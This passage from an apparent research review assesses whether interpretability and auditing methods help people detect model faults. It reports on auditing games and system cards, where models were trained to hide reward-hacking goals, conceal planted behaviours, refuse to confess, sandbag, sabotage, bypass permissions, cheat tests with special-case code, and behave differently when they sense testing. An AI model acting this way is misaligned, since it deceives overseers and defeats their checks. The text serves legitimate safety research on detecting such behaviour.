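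Hidden influences also occur without a deliberate hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates with identical CVs but different names. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender when reasoning about such decisions, but the names affected how often Qwen3-8B made particular remarks about a candidate. In a statistical analysis, differences in these remarks accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and white men, though the result was significant for only five of the eight CVs. Searching the reasoning for mentions of ethnicity would therefore have revealed little of this bias.

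Tracing a model's internals can reveal that it used a hint it didn't mention, without rerunning the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which a user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do, along with an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model's written steps looked like a calculation, but the attribution graph showed it working backwards from the user's answer. The graph could show this because the answer's influence was concentrated in one intermediate number. A hint that slightly biases a hundred sentences would be much harder to find, since each graph explains only one token.

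Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare a model's explanation with its internal states on a larger scale. Asked for the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model might answer "Sweden" and then explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film. The researchers check whether they can detect Bergman in the activations from when the model answered. These are the shares of explanations whose intermediate step they could detect:

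| Model | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Detecting Bergman doesn't show that the answer depended on him, and failing to detect him may only mean the method missed him. The test also looks only for what the explanation mentions, so it can't find a hint the explanation leaves out.

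## Whether either kind of explanation helps people find faults

An explanation can be right about a model and still not help the person reading it. Someone responsible for a model usually wants to predict what it will do next, or to find a fault before its users do. To show that an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who spend the same time reading the model's answers or editing its prompts, but few studies do this.

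### Questions built to break a model

One of the clearest successes for word scores is *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, in which Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to three question-answering networks. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", a network that answered questions about photos correctly said "very". The scores suggested that it relied on a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". It still answered "very" when the researchers asked how *spherical* the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

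Across many questions, words such as "there", "what" and "how" usually scored high, while nouns often scored close to zero. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet", the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. It also kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color". But it kept 44% of its accuracy with no question at all, which makes this result less striking.

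They then wrote phrases that add nothing to a question but contain high-scoring words, such as "in not many words", and attached them to the questions. As a control, they tried equally empty phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". They did the same with a network that answers questions about tables. The figures below count an answer as correct only if the network got it right with every phrase:

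| Network | Original accuracy | With phrases of high-scoring words | With control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photos | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Questions about tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The attack phrases based on the scores did far more damage than the control phrases, which tested whether any odd addition would confuse a network. The comparison is slightly unfair because the tables network was tested with four attack phrases and only two control phrases, but two of the attack phrases were enough to cut its accuracy to 5.6%.

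The scores also showed that the tables network got some answers right for the wrong reason. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the network selected the first row of the table because of the word "gold". That answer was right only because the rows happened to be in order of rank. When the rows were rearranged, the network's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

For the third network, which answered questions about a passage, the scores helped predict the effect of a new input. An existing attack adds a misleading sentence to the passage. The attack failed 63% of the time when the added sentence left out a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that integrated gradients can't guarantee that such predictions are correct, but for this network they were evidently better than guessing.

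Two of the researchers had helped invent integrated gradients, and nobody tried to break the same networks without the scores. Part of the fault was also already known. In a 2016 study that Mudrakarta and colleagues cite, Agrawal and colleagues gave similar networks longer and longer fragments of each question and found that a small fragment often produced the same answer as the whole question. That simpler test shows that a network ignores words, but not which words will lead it to a wrong answer, so the scores do seem to have helped.

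### Faults that nobody suspects

The photo network's fault affected ordinary questions, so almost any example could reveal it. Other faults appear only when an input contains something unusual. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). One classifier, which estimated age from X-rays of hands, learned to associate a tag with patients who had not reached puberty. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

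When an image contained the tag, score maps for the faulty models highlighted it, so someone who already suspected the tag could have seen it in the map. But the maps for sound models often highlighted it too. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For integrated gradients on dog-breed classifiers, the similarity was 0.79 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for one that ignored it. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 against 0.46. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

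Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw just the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad scores pixels, and a second method shows the training images that most influenced a prediction. The third, TCAV, uses the network's activations to measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names. These are the median ratings:

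| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV led warned people to do so. Their conclusion is fair, since 3 is the middle of the scale. But unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, though not enough to stop anyone from using the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and also gives a more optimistic view of detecting unknown shortcuts.

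A defender of these methods can reply that a method may be good for checking a suspected fault even if it can't reveal an unsuspected one. Adebayo and colleagues' advice is consistent with this. To confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut, they recommend scoring inputs that contain the shortcut with respect to the answer it supposedly causes.

The reply is reasonable, but it is a weak defense of word scores when the model reads text. Someone who suspects a word can rewrite it and run the model again, which tests the suspicion directly and avoids the false alarms that the dog-breed maps would have caused. Scores are more useful when there are too many candidates to edit one at a time, as when ContextCite was used to search documents for hidden instructions.

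### Triggers that are not in the data

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) object that methods that score inputs can describe only how a model handles the inputs it is given. The worst failures may come from inputs nobody has thought to try. And a user who already has a revealing input might learn just as much by looking at the model's answer. Adebayo and colleagues mention a large 2021 study that gives this second point some support. In it, Nguyen and colleagues found that score maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

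To test methods for finding such failures, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley-face sticker made it label a photo "bullfrog", and a fork in the photo made it choose "cicada". They first tested 16 scoring methods on images that already showed a sticker. Most struggled to mark the sticker better than a simple edge detector did. The test was strict because the researchers compared each method's map with the sticker's whole area, and a person might notice the sticker from a much rougher map.

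They then tested nine methods that create or search for images likely to produce a chosen answer, without needing an example that contains the trigger. Participants looked at the resulting images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. There were 1,000 participants, with 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and participants averaged less than 50% with even the best single methods. No method helped people recognise triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Finding the trigger would be harder in a real investigation, where nobody supplies a list of eight options that includes the right answer.

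Casper and colleagues conclude that these methods achieve more than scoring methods while requiring less. The evidence is indirect, because they tested one kind of method by comparing maps and the other by questioning people. But their point about unseen inputs doesn't depend on that comparison. If a language model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, word scores for ordinary prompts won't reveal the phrase. Attribution graphs have the same limitation, since each one explains an answer to a single prompt.

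Scores for known inputs can still suggest where to look for faults. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have used such scores to search for small changes to a text that fool a language model. Scores for existing questions also led Mudrakarta and colleagues to new questions that the networks got wrong. In both cases, however, the new inputs were close to ones the researchers already had.

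### Predicting a model from highlights

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

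In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the other version, students saw an explanation for the original input, then predicted how the model would respond to an edited one. The researchers balanced inputs the model got right with inputs it got wrong, so students couldn't do well simply by working out the true answer.

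On text, the students averaged 62.7% accuracy before seeing any explanations. LIME's word scores raised this by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −8.6 to +10.6). On the income table, they started at 70.7%, and LIME raised their accuracy by 11.3 points (interval 2.4 to 20.1).

Neither result is very secure. The interval for text includes a substantial benefit, so the study doesn't show that highlights are useless. The gain on the income table was the only significant result among ten comparisons, across five kinds of explanation and two kinds of data. If none of the explanations worked, at least one result this strong would still appear about 13% of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. The students also made their second predictions after more time with the examples, so practice could explain part of the gain.

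Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate the explanations, and the ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped with edited inputs. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people's approval is a poor test of an explanation.

In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparable test of internal methods, using language models instead of people to make the predictions. Tools that read activations gave no overall benefit, though they helped in some cases. For the script with misleading parameter names, one tool described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In other cases, the tool missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

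Training models to predict their own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of thousands of prompt edits to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both models also became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training had included no hints. This training makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, but it doesn't explain how the model produces its answers.

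### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden fault, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the goal.

This is a success for auditing, but four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed. The same study also used methods that don't involve reading activations, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. But in another game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who had access only to the models' inputs and outputs couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

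Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent in place of human investigators, so that they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the overall success rates:

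| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model that writes many pieces of text for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| A second model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes the openings of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Changes to the target's activations that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Their prompting techniques did no better than plain chat when the agent had to use them without a second model, so the variety of prompts seems to explain much of the tools' advantage. Trying to make the target more honest backfired because the target often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

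Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat alone and 46.9% of the time, on average, with one of five internal tools. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average.

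One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism towards proposed AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the prompting tools led to success in 15 attempts each, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, led to success in 14. For a different behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it found this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 on another.

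An agent can also get the right evidence from a tool and still miss the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such evidence better.

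Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after a narrow round of training. This comparison revealed the subject of the training more accurately than the simpler method of prompting did, but a behaviour that develops gradually may not leave such clear traces in the activations.

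*AuditBench* didn't test attribution graphs or word scores, so its results don't show whether either would have helped. Lindsey and colleagues prefer to judge a method, like a microscope, by what people discover with it. They say their methods can sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that isn't clear from a model's responses. The published examples show that tracing can work, but they are selected successes, so they don't show how often it works or whether prompting would have found the same things.

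### Internal analysis in system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic frequently uses tools like the ones they studied in its system-card evaluations. As examples, they cite claims in recent cards that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions and that a model was aware its clean-up code hid what it had done wrong.

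The claim about the permissions bypass is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it considered the bypass illegitimate. Reading the activations doesn't test that. Researchers would have to change the prompt or the activations and see whether the model still bypassed the restriction, and a change that isolates one cause is often hard to design. The activations are also often recorded after the model has acted, and a model that represents its past action as deceptive didn't necessarily intend to deceive anyone beforehand.

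Most of these case studies don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so we usually can't tell how much the internal tools added. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that developers state which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tools, and treat causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive. They still consider the tools valuable because a tool can flag a concept, such as concealment, that investigators weren't searching for, which can give them a new hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic research, and a convincing account of what a model "believed" could easily create such confidence.

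Methods based on conversation have also contributed to system cards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and uncovered some of the behaviours in the Claude 4 system card, including what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of Anthropic's methods for auditing models before release. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The test was fairly easy because the three models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

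The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier provides stronger evidence for internal methods. Suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested revealed misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's existing tests had missed. The researchers changed the model and observed the result, so the finding doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation. However, they didn't trace the steps behind any particular answer, and they needed only one internal direction whose removal changed the model's behaviour.
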